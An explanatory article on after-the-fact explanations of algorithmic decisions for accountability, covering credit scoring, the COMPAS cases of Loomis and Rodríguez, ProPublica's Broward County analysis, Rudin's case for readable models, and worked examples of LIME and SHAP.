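# Explaining past decisions of AI models for accountability

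## What it means to explain a decision after it was made

Banks, welfare offices, employers and courts use statistical models and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people or to advise the officials who do. When a decision goes against someone, that person, a regulator or a judge may ask why. A retrospective explanation is an account, produced after the decision, of why the model made it. Engineers use these explanations to find faults, and the explanations matter for accountability when people outside the organisation that used the model can use them to question what it did. Whether they can depends on what the organisation kept, what kind of model it ran and whether anyone can check the explanation against the model.

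### One refusal, two lenders

Suppose an applicant asks two lenders for the same loan and both refuse. One lender awards points for items on the application, adds them up and compares the total with a cut-off, which it set according to how much risk it will accept. The cut-off is 200 and the applicant has 190. The case is invented, but *Scoring and Modeling*, a March 2007 chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for US bank examiners, describes this standard kind of points table.

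| Item | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 64 | 88 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 44 | 46 |
| Time at current address | 35 | 38 | 44 |
| Existing debt | 70 | 56 | 62 |
| Total | 190 | 202 | 240 |

After the decision, the points lender can write out the whole calculation, and the applicant can check it by hand. Anyone can also work out that ten more points, from any row, would have changed the result. Naming the main reason is harder. US law requires a lender to give its principal reasons for a refusal, and *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on that rule, accepts more than one way of picking them. The lender may look for the items on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. The main reason is then time in the current job, at 19 points short.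 Or the lender may compare the applicant with everyone who applied, which makes income the main reason, at 28 points short. Either notice would satisfy the rule, but each would give the applicant a different idea of what went wrong.

The tree lender uses 500 decision trees, which a computer built from records of past loans. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the application, such as whether income is above 30,000 or whether the applicant has held the job for two years, and ends in a vote to lend or refuse. The majority decides. Suppose 290 trees voted to refuse an applicant. The lender could print the applicant's path through every tree. At eight questions per tree, the printout would be 4,000 lines long, and although it would record the complete calculation, nobody could find a reason for the refusal in it.

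So the tree lender has to do more. It can run the model again with a higher income and see whether the vote flips, or it can divide the result among the inputs, which researchers call feature attribution. Each input's share depends on what the applicant's value is compared with. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) illustrates this with salary. If a model only accepts applications with a salary, the analyst cannot test what happens without one and must substitute some other salary, and it is unclear which. The points lender also had to choose a comparison, but its applicant can check the chosen reason against the full sum, while the tree lender's applicant has only the chosen reason.

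### When the explanation comes, and where it comes from

The term "post hoc", Latin for "after this", has caused a good deal of confusion because it leads people to mix up the timing of an explanation with its source. The timing is whether somebody gives the explanation before or after the decision. The source is either the model's own form or a method added later. A model has built-in interpretability if its form is simple enough for people to follow its calculation. A post hoc method is a technique that people apply to a finished model without such a form. "After" here means after the model was built, regardless of when the decision was made.

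Both readable models and post hoc methods can provide explanations before or after a decision. A lender that scores applicants with a points table can publish the table before anyone applies, then send a refused applicant the filled-in version. A lender that uses decision trees too complex to read can apply a post hoc method to publish a simplified summary before it makes any decisions, and can analyse a particular refusal when the applicant complains. Whether lenders and courts should use only readable models is a separate dispute that recurs in the arguments over COMPAS, a criminal-risk score.

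Being able to read a model is not enough to explain a decision it made in the past. If the points lender refused the applicant in January and revised its table in March, the March table gives the wrong score. The inputs also change, since lenders usually update credit reports monthly. The FDIC chapter describes how a scoring model might use a borrower's highest past balance when a report lacks their credit limit. The borrower then appears closer to the limit than they are, which lowers the score. If the bureau fills in the missing limit before anyone investigates, rerunning the same table may give a pass, leaving the refusal unexplained. To explain January's decision, the lender needs the inputs exactly as the model received them, along with the version of the table and the cut-off used at the time.

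The law treats people as able to explain a decision after they have made it. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), the report of a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, points out that a doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis can still supply them when a patient sues. Software keeps a record of a decision only if its designers provide for one, but that record can store inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly, which a doctor's memory cannot. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) would give organisations an explicit duty to run any later test on the version of the model that made the decision, and would count missing evidence against them.

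### How closely an explanation fits the model

A common way to explain the tree lender's refusal is to fit a simple model, called a surrogate model, that imitates the complex one, and use it to explain the decision. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe the procedure for an imaginary applicant called Steve. An algorithm constructs a linear model, in effect a points table, that would also have refused Steve. The lender then reports the weights in that table, such as those for his income or debts, as the reasons. A second applicant, Stacey, would get different weights from the same lender, because a linear model can closely approximate the complex model near one applicant but not across all applicants.

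Steve's table is a local explanation, an account of one decision. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across everyone who might apply. A surrogate can be used for either, but Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between how simple the surrogate is, how many cases it covers and how accurately it covers them. They think local surrogates are useful to experts who know where the approximation stops being accurate, but doubt their value to the people whom the decisions affect. Steve, for example, cannot tell how far from his own case the weights still hold.

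Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation matches what actually produced the model's output. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose a way to measure it. If f(x) is the model's decision on an application x, and e(x) is the decision the explanation predicts, then the explanation is locally faithful when e(x′) = f(x′) for every x′ that is identical to x or differs from it slightly. An investigator could alter Steve's application in 100 small ways and find that the explanation correctly predicts the model's decision 93 times. A regulator could set a minimum rate of agreement, or require faithfulness only for certain kinds of case.

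The measure is useful, but it falls short of the definition because two formulas can agree on every application anyone tries and still rely on different inputs. If incomes are higher in some postcodes than in others, a surrogate built on income may imitate trees that split on postcode, and only someone who varies the postcode alone will notice. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that, without assumptions about the model, common local methods give the recipient no reliable information about it. Counterfactual explanations, which state what change to the input would have changed the decision, are uninformative in this sense for smooth functions in general, but become informative for functions whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate. A vote among trees changes in jumps, so that guarantee does not cover the tree lender's model. The paper conjectures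 more broadly that useful local explanations exist for every applicant only if the model was already simple.

### What the law wants to know

Courts seldom ask for anything close to a full description of a model. Doshi-Velez and colleagues surveyed the situations in which US law requires people to explain their decisions. They found little consistency in when the law requires an explanation, but fairly consistent expectations of what it should contain. An explanation should let an observer determine how much a given input influenced the output by answering at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases had different outcomes or two different cases had the same outcome.

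The points lender can answer all of these from its table and its files, and the tree lender can answer them by experiment. If the applicant suspects that race played a part, someone can resubmit the application with only the race changed, and a different result is enough evidence for the legal question. This test doesn't require inspecting the inside of the model, so the lender keeps its trade secrets. The working group therefore distinguishes explanation from transparency, since a court doesn't need to know how bits flow through a computer, just as it doesn't need to know how signals flow through a banker's neurons.

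The experiment has limits. It cannot work if race is not among the inputs, even though a model can still reconstruct race from data such as shopping habits. The working group therefore concludes that somebody has to collect a sensitive attribute to show that a model does not use it by proxy. This is also a problem when a lawsuit depends on a factor that nobody thought of beforehand, since an analyst cannot look for proxies for age in data that never recorded age.

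Explanation is only one of several tools for accountability. Statistics may show that a lender approves more men than women with other factors held equal, though they cannot establish blame for a single refusal. Strict product liability makes explanation largely unnecessary because a manufacturer must pay for injuries from a badly designed product, whatever its reasons for the design.

### Answering to a forum

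An explanation changes nothing for the lender if nobody can act on it. Most writers on algorithms now start from the definition of accountability that the political scientist Mark Bovens gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need only be possible, and they may be informal, such as bad publicity. On this definition, publishing its points table on a website makes a lender transparent but not accountable, because nobody in particular is examining it.

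In the loan case, the actor is the lender, not the 500 trees. The applicant can ask questions but usually cannot impose consequences, and so needs a regulator, an ombudsman or a judge. For this reason, *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the affected public to the relationship as a third party, with courts often arbitrating between the public and the developers. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) adds a further stage, changing the system itself, and argues that punishment is only a means to better decisions later. Accountability also relies on records. *Accountability Capture* (2025) treats any form of record-keeping as potential support for accountability if it helps an actor give its account to a forum.

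A forum may want to know about the system as a whole. In an audit, someone other than the system's operators examines it against a stated standard. Kun traces the method to studies of discrimination in which two testers who differ only in, say, ethnicity approach the same landlord. An auditor could send the tree lender similarly matched pairs of applications. The result would not decide our applicant's case, because a small average disadvantage for a group does not show that the lender wronged any particular member of it. Conversely, Huang and Grote (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a model can perform similarly across groups and still refuse one person who would have passed had she been white.

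The applicant may also want recourse or contestation. Recourse is what a person can do to get a better decision next time, such as staying in the job for another year. Contestation is a demand that somebody review, correct or revoke the decision already made. Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative, because it presupposes that the refusal was sound, and contestation as adversarial. The two require different facts. Advice is useful only if it concerns something the applicant can change, whereas a discrimination complaint usually concerns something she cannot, such as race or age. Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision, and they require an explanation to provide only enough to trigger a review.

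*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that a post hoc explanation cannot meet even that standard, because a person who disputes a surrogate is disputing an approximation built by a different system. That seems right about Steve's table. But the argument does not apply to a test in which someone alters the application and reruns the lender's model, because the answer then comes from the model itself.

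Who gets to run such tests may matter more than how good the explanation is. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the resolved disputes, complainants who obtained some evidence about the system's inputs, outputs or workings won 101 of 109 cases. Those who obtained none won 1 of 11, and the losers included four who had received detailed explanations. These figures do not show that obtaining evidence causes complainants to win, because one person coded all the cases and complainants with strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. But the figures are consistent with the difficulty a borrower faces when she is told that her debts are too high and cannot find out which debts the lender counted.

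### Explaining is not justifying

Explaining a refusal means saying what caused it, while justifying it means showing that it was right, or at least permissible. Babic and colleagues take this distinction from the philosophy of action, where a motivating reason is what moved someone to act and a normative reason is what counts in favour of the act. They argue that post hoc methods are supposed to provide motivating reasons but fail to, and that people subject to automated decisions have a stronger claim to a justification anyway. Their model is the appeal court, where the judge assesses whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not investigate what really moved the trial judge.

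They also show that a perfectly clear explanation can give people good reason to distrust a decision. For example, a simple, open formula for allocating donor organs might weigh all the proper factors and then mark down any patient who drives a red sports car. Credit law similarly requires a lender's notice to be true, but not persuasive. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender whose scoring system counted the age of the applicant's car must say so, even if the link between old cars and unpaid loans is unclear.

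But the sports car example also counts against the view that justification is enough. People can object to that rule only because they can see it. If the hospital had hidden the formula, it could have defended most of its allocations with respectable medical reasons, and each would have looked sound on appeal. Babic and colleagues concede a version of this in a footnote, saying that an appellate judge would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. Causes matter when the stated reasons may be a cover, or when nobody knew what the real reasons were. If the tree lender's files show that the vote was decided by a balance used in place of a missing credit limit, the lender has fully explained its refusal and given the applicant grounds to have it reversed.

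## COMPAS: explaining a secret criminal risk score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. US jails, courts and parole boards use it to help decide whom to release, how closely to supervise people and, in some states, how to sentence them. Its developer, Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, treats the formula as a trade secret. The people it scores therefore cannot see the formula, even though it may be hardly more complicated than a points table. The tree lender's model had a different problem, because nobody could have found a reason in its 500 trees even with a full printout.

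### What Eric Loomis could see

According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge then received a report on him with his COMPAS scores attached. Three bars showed his pretrial risk, his risk of committing any new crime and his risk of committing a violent crime, each on a scale from one to ten. All three were high.

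The report warned that the scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone or for how long, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his history under supervision), and the risk assessment. The two consecutive sentences totaled six years in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions with the answers, including 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole, but not how much each answer counted or how the program turned the answers into a score. David Thompson, an expert witness for the defence, pointed out that the judge did not know the comparison group either, or even whether it came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Without the formula, neither side could prove how COMPAS used Loomis's sex. The defence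 thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with other men.

### What the court allowed

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing among other things that the secrecy violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his request in July 2016. It reasoned that he could check the 21 answers against his own record and use other facts to argue that the scores were wrong, and that he and the judge had seen the same document.

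But the court limited how judges may use a score. They may consider it in assessing, for instance, whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the deciding factor. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups, not individuals, and that some researchers have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. The report must also state that nobody had yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population and that its makers did not design it for sentencing.

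The ruling is least convincing on whether the score affected Loomis's own sentence. The trial judge said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it, and the higher court accepted this. The judge's statement is itself a retrospective explanation, and nobody can test it by having him decide the case again without having seen the score. He also said that the score had corroborated what he saw in Loomis's history. Yet Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which the court cited, describes the scores as based largely on criminal history. The judge may therefore have counted the same arrests twice and taken the second count for confirmation, and he could not check this without knowing the score's weights.

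Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Over her objection, the court had refused a brief from Northpointe on the subject. The US Supreme Court asked the federal government for its view of the case and then declined to hear it, as the legal blog Written Description (2017) noted. Loomis's sentence stood, and the main change was the warnings.

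### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

The Wisconsin court relied on the idea that a person who can check the inputs to his score can defend himself. The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) reports that a New York parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez release in 2016 because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He found a wrong answer on his form, but he did not know the weights, so he could not show how the mistake had affected his score, and he could not get anyone to correct it. In 2017 he went back to the board with the same faulty score, argued for release despite it, and left prison that May.

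By then Rodríguez had persuaded prisoners with similar backgrounds to show him their results, according to Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017). One man's form matched his except for question 19, which concerns misconduct in prison. Then staff reassessed another prisoner and changed his answer to that question from "yes" to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1. A lender could run the same experiment by resubmitting an application with one item changed, but Rodríguez had to wait for it to happen to someone else. The result was strong evidence that the question mattered, but it didn't prove what his own score would have been, because changing the same answer can move two people's scores by different amounts.

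*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) concludes from Rodríguez's case that people need to see how the score is calculated as well as their inputs. Stewart proposes a right to make the operator rerun the model with altered inputs and tell people whether the result changes, which would leave the formula secret. A single rerun with the wrong answer corrected would have given Rodríguez what he needed. New York did not disclose the formula. The law professor Martha Rayner was still objecting to the secrecy of the parole board's version of COMPAS in a *Times Union* commentary summarised by Fordham Law News (2023).

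### Counting the errors in Broward County

Outsiders can learn something about a secret formula if they obtain enough of its results. The news organisation ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters narrowed these to the 11,757 people scored before trial, matched them with later criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked who had been arrested for a new crime within two years. They had two years of records for 7,214 people, and estimated from a sample that about 4 per cent of the matches were wrong. COMPAS labels scores from 1 to 4 as low, and the reporters treated anything higher as a prediction of a new arrest.

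| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, but scored medium or high | 45% of those not rearrested | 23% of those not rearrested |
| Rearrested, but scored low | 28% of those rearrested | 48% of those rearrested |
| Scored medium or high, and rearrested | 63% of those scored medium or high | 59% of those scored medium or high |

Northpointe disputed the charge of racial bias using a different definition of fairness. The table shows why the two definitions lead to different conclusions. A medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for black and white defendants, but among people who were not rearrested, black defendants were almost twice as likely to have received one. These figures are also open to dispute, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in how ProPublica assembled its two-year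 data.

These counts don't explain what drove the scores, so the reporters fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the sum into a probability. It used defendants' race, age, sex, earlier offences, current charge and whether they were later rearrested to predict which of 6,172 defendants had a medium or high score. Unlike the table that the lender fitted around Steve, this surrogate model was global. By its estimate, black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants who matched them on the other factors.

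### How a surrogate can give a false reason

The surrogate sorted people into only three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) and treated everyone in a group as the same age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that COMPAS does not treat age this way, and that the difference undermines the finding about race.

They began with Northpointe's guide, which gives the violence score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three subscales, one of them for history of violence. If age is simply multiplied by a weight, its effect on a graph is a straight line. To test this, they looked for people with no criminal history before their current arrest. These people should have the lowest possible scores for their age, so they should form a straight bottom edge on a graph of scores against age. But the edge was bent. The raw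 general score, before the program converts it to a number from 1 to 10, fell by 0.056 for each year of age up to about 33, by 0.033 up to about 50 and by 0.021 after that. By this curve, a man of 26 scores 0.78 points higher than a man of 44 because of age alone, while ProPublica's surrogate treats them as the same age.

An invented example shows how this can make an effect of age look like an effect of race. Suppose a score ignores race and rates everyone under 35 as high risk and everyone else as low. In the group aged 25 to 45, 60 of 100 black defendants and 40 of 100 white defendants are under 35. In a regression that includes race but measures age only by group, black defendants of the "same" age are one and a half times as likely to get a high score. Without a finer measure of age, the difference appears as an effect of race. Black defendants in Broward County did tend to be younger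 than white ones, as the 2018 draft of the study noted.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the scores and trained several kinds of model to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. The models with race and those without it were almost equally accurate, so the researchers concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once one accounts for age and criminal history.

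This result is weaker than it may seem, because adding race reduced the error in all eight of Rudin and colleagues' comparisons, though only by 2 or 3 per cent. They also lacked the answers to all 12 questions on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse, which they suspect are correlated with race. Only Northpointe could confirm the reconstruction. ProPublica's error counts do not depend on a surrogate, so this dispute does not affect them. Rudin and colleagues object that a score based on age alone would look just as unfair by ProPublica's measure. If so, age is a likely cause of the gap, but that does not settle whether a court should accept the gap.

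Outside researchers made several mistakes about the score that the company could have prevented by publishing the formula. The 2018 draft said that ProPublica had assumed a linear relationship with age, and the published version corrected this to say that ProPublica had used three broad age groups. Northpointe's representatives replied that the guide was an informal description for practitioners and that the treatment of variables such as age was beyond its scope. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker answer that the guide had printed an equation. They also report that the company corrected them for counting charges instead of arrests. When they redid the analysis with arrests, criminal history seemed to matter more clearly. In equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company complained that other researchers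 had treated all 137 items on its questionnaire as inputs to the risk score, although most are used only to assess a person's needs.

Secrecy also hides ordinary mistakes. Rudin and colleagues found a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, who had the lowest possible score for violence. According to the guide, only age can lower a score, so a clerk may have entered his record wrongly or left it out, but outsiders can't tell whether that happened.

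### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, drew a general lesson in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*. She uses "black box" to mean a model that people cannot understand, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret.

She argues that a simplified explanation must differ from the black box in some cases, since otherwise people could use the explanation to make the decisions and throw the black box away. In those cases the explanation is wrong, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether her case is one of them. She also argues that when decisions rest on a table of meaningful facts, such as ages and earlier offences, a readable model often predicts as well as a complicated one. Where it does, the black box adds a risk of false explanations without predicting any better,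 so she concludes that nobody should use one when liberty or health is at stake.

Replying to Brandon Garrett, another commentator on their study, Rudin and colleagues argue that a judge who does not know how much a defendant's age contributed to a score cannot sensibly adjust the score for something the database leaves out, such as a new drug treatment programme. The judge can only ignore the score or follow it more or less blindly.

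The best-known evidence on accuracy comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches through possible lists of if-then rules for one that is both short and accurate. Rudin and colleagues print one of its results for predicting rearrest. It predicts a new arrest for anyone who fits at least one of these descriptions, and no arrest for everyone else:

- a man aged 19 or 20
- a person aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences
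- a person of any age with more than three earlier offences

COMPAS was right about 4,716 of the 7,214 people in ProPublica's table, or 65 per cent. Rudin and colleagues report that very simple rules like these predict about as well as COMPAS and as the most powerful machine-learning methods. Abrahamson's opinion in Loomis cites a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests did as well as COMPAS. None of these tools predicts very well. Predicting "no arrest" for everybody in ProPublica's table would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

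A hypothetical defendant, Daniel, is 22 and has two earlier offences. He fits the middle description, so the list predicts an arrest. He can see why, and that the prediction would have been different with only one earlier offence. If a clerk has credited him with another man's offence, he can prove that the mistake changed the result, which Rodríguez never could. He can also see that the prediction will change when he turns 23, and his lawyer can ask the judge how much weight such a rule deserves.

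### How unfaithful are post hoc explanations?

Lawyers have made a similar case against post hoc methods. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) find three faults in the explanations these methods produce. The explanations are not unique, so a person cannot plan around the one she receives. They are "insincere-by-design" because they need not contain the actual reasons for the decision. And because a separate procedure generates them afterwards, they give no basis for blame, which usually depends on knowing why someone acted. ProPublica's regression fits the first two descriptions well. It included race as a reason for the scores, but other models were nearly as accurate without race, and nobody outside the company could tell which was closer to the real formula.

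More recent work has strengthened this side. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that common local methods can be uninformative. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* adds that tiny changes to an input can produce a very different explanation while the prediction stays the same, and attributes this to imitating a complicated function with a simple one.

The criticism is fair to surrogates and to popular techniques such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate each input's share in a prediction. It does not apply to rerunning the model with a changed input. When prison staff changed one answer and a score fell from 8 to 1, the new score came from COMPAS itself. Stewart's proposed right to reruns relies on getting results directly from the model in this way. One of the disputes that Stewart collected was resolved without a rerun. In 2023 the US agency that enforces employment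 discrimination law obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup after showing, from patterns in the results, that its hiring software filtered out applicants over 55. Rudin's premise about unfaithful explanations is therefore a good reason to distrust an explanation that nobody can check against the model, but a weaker reason to forbid every model that people cannot read.

### Do readable models predict as well?

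The evidence on predicting rearrest supports Rudin's view. Babic and Cohen doubt that her view holds in every field. Like Rudin, they favour readable models where these are suitable, but they think that in medicine and some other fields the most accurate systems cannot take a readable form. They would rather have lawmakers face that trade-off openly than avoid it by relying on explanations they call "fool's gold".

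Images and text are the hardest cases. A single dot in an X-ray has no meaning by itself, unlike an age or a number of arrests, so a list of rules about thousands of dots would help a doctor no more than the tree lender's printout helped the applicant. No decision tree can read and write ordinary text as a language model does. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* accepts Rudin's criticism of post hoc methods but argues that the spread of language models has removed the choice she offered.

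The paper proposes using the language model to extract facts, but not to make the decision. In a benefits claim, the model would read the documents and pick out facts such as the claimant's income and residency. A Bayesian network, a diagram of how facts affect one another's probability, would then assess eligibility. Experts would draw up the network in advance, and a claimant could challenge any link in it. The paper acknowledges that turning text into the network's inputs is still an unsolved problem. If the language model misread a payslip, the calculation would be readable but would use the wrong income. The claimant would be better off than Rodríguez because, if she noticed the error, she could show how it had affected the result.

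### Who pays for them?

Companies keep formulas secret partly to recover what they spent on them. Rudin and colleagues grant that COMPAS took years of sociological research and that it was reasonable to protect the investment, but they argue that academics will gladly build such models for free and that software can now derive one from data quickly. This argument addresses the cost of building a model better than the cost of maintaining it. The Wisconsin court warned that agencies must keep adjusting risk scores as populations change. Wisconsin chose COMPAS for statewide use in 2012, and by 2016 it had not finished testing the tool on its own population. A free rule list would need the same upkeep, and an agency that skimps on maintaining a tool it pays for may well neglect a free one too.

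Northpointe also objected that the search CORELS uses is not simple. Rudin and colleagues answer that only the finished model has to be simple. That is true for Daniel, who can check his result without knowing how CORELS found the rules. An auditor who wants to know why the list contains these rules and not others will also need to examine the search.

### Many models, many reasons

The auditor's question matters because many models can be equally accurate. Rudin and colleagues mention an analysis that considered all the models that closely imitate COMPAS and identified those that rely most and least on race. COMPAS has only one formula, so an imitation that relies on different factors gives a false reason for a score, however well it predicts the scores.

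Readable models avoid that problem but have a related one. A second list, just as accurate as the one above, might predict an arrest for anyone with three or more earlier offences and for nobody else. That list would not predict an arrest for Daniel. The original list still gives him the true reason for his result, but it is the reason only because somebody chose that list over the other. Rudin finds the existence of many accurate models encouraging, because the more there are, the more likely it is that one of them is readable. That helps the agency choosing a model, but Daniel is still owed an explanation of the choice, which the rules themselves cannot provide.

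### When a readable rule is unjust

The CORELS list predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no earlier offences, but predicts no arrest for a woman of the same age and record. Loomis objected to being scored partly on his sex, but he could not find out how COMPAS used it. The Wisconsin court allowed its use, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate. With a readable list, a court would at least know what it was approving. Rudin and colleagues say that they do not recommend the list, and that people can criticise it because they can see it.

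However, criticism may change nothing. Green argues in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* that risk scores leave officials a great deal of discretion and are a poor way to reduce imprisonment. Making the formulas public would fix neither fault. Amsterdam's readable model for welfare applications raises similar doubts outside criminal justice. In April 2025, ProPublica reported on a Louisiana law that gives much of the parole board's power to a risk score called TIGER, which blocks early release for thousands of prisoners. The score is based on facts about prisoners' pasts, which they cannot change, and does not count their efforts to reform. One prisoner, Calvin Alexander, believed he had done everything the board asked of him. An accurate explanation of his score would show him that none of it had counted and that he would have to challenge the law instead.

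## LIME and SHAP tested on models built to deceive them

LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for explaining single decisions of models that nobody can read. An analyst feeds the model altered versions of a case and works out from the outputs how much each input contributed. Neither method requires the formula, so a regulator could use them on a secret score like COMPAS as well as on the tree lender's 500 trees. But the analyst has to make choices that affect the explanation, and researchers have shown that a model's owner can rig the model so that both methods give a false explanation.

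### How LIME works

A made-up credit-scoring model can illustrate both LIME and SHAP. An applicant with a clean record scores 700. Late payments alone lower the score to 640, and high debt alone lowers it to 660. Having both lowers it to 520, because the model treats the combination as especially risky. A woman with both problems asks why she scored 520.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* An analyst would apply it to her score in four steps:

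1. Make many altered copies of her application, each with some features removed at random. Here that means removing the late payments, the high debt or both.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles her real application.
4. Fit a linear surrogate model, like Steve's points table, to the scores, so that the copies with the most weight influence it most. The points are the explanation.

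Suppose the analyst has equal numbers of copies with each of the four combinations and cuts a copy's weight to a third for each problem removed. The best-fitting table starts at 745 points and subtracts 120 for late payments and 100 for high debt. It gives the woman 525, close to her actual score of 520. It gives someone with a clean record 745, compared with the model's 700, because copies with neither problem had only a ninth of the weight of copies with both.

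In symbols, the explanation of a case x is the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the complex model, z is an altered copy of x, and z′ lists which features the copy still has. The weight πₓ(z) falls as z becomes less like x. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. Ω(g) penalizes complicated explanations, and they used it to limit how many features an explanation could contain.

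The analyst has to choose σ, which determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. If the analyst had weighted all the copies equally, the woman's deductions would have been 100 and 80. If copies with neither problem had been given almost no weight, the deductions would have been 140 and 120. When a model's output bends sharply even close to the case, no linear model will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the misfit and reporting it to the user.

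LIME can be very useful for finding a model's faults. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program classified 94 per cent of the test posts correctly, a figure that would have misled a developer who looked at nothing else. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group.

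### How SHAP divides a score

Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a formula that game theorists devised for dividing a joint gain among players. The analyst starts from a reference case, changes its inputs to the applicant's one at a time and notes how much the score moves at each change. Since the order matters, the analyst averages over all possible orders:

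φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J of inputs that does not contain input j. There are d inputs. v(J) is the score when the inputs in J have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in J come before j.

Two inputs can be added in only two orders. Starting from a clean record with a score of 700, adding late payments first lowers the score by 60 to 640, and adding high debt then lowers it by 120 to 520. In the other order, high debt lowers the score by 40 and late payments then lower it by 140. The average change is −100 for late payments and −80 for high debt, which add up to −180, the whole gap between 700 and 520.

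Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the score has a certain set of desirable properties. This makes SHAP sound less arbitrary than LIME, but the analyst still has to choose the reference case. If the analyst compares the woman with somebody who also has late payments, that feature is the same for both, so it gets no share.

| The woman compared with someone who has | That person's score | Share for late payments | Share for high debt |
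|---|---|---|---|
| A clean record | 700 | −100 | −80 |
| Late payments only | 640 | 0 | −120 |
| High debt only | 660 | −140 | 0 |

Analysts usually compare an applicant with a group and average the results. If nine in ten people in the group have clean records and the rest have only late payments, the woman's shares are −90 for late payments and −84 for high debt. If more than one in seven have late payments, high debt becomes her main reason, although neither she nor the model has changed.

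### What a refusal notice must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US refusal notice to give specific principal reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). A lender with a complex model might run SHAP and list the inputs with the largest shares in the notice. It would have to choose a reference group, as the points lender did.

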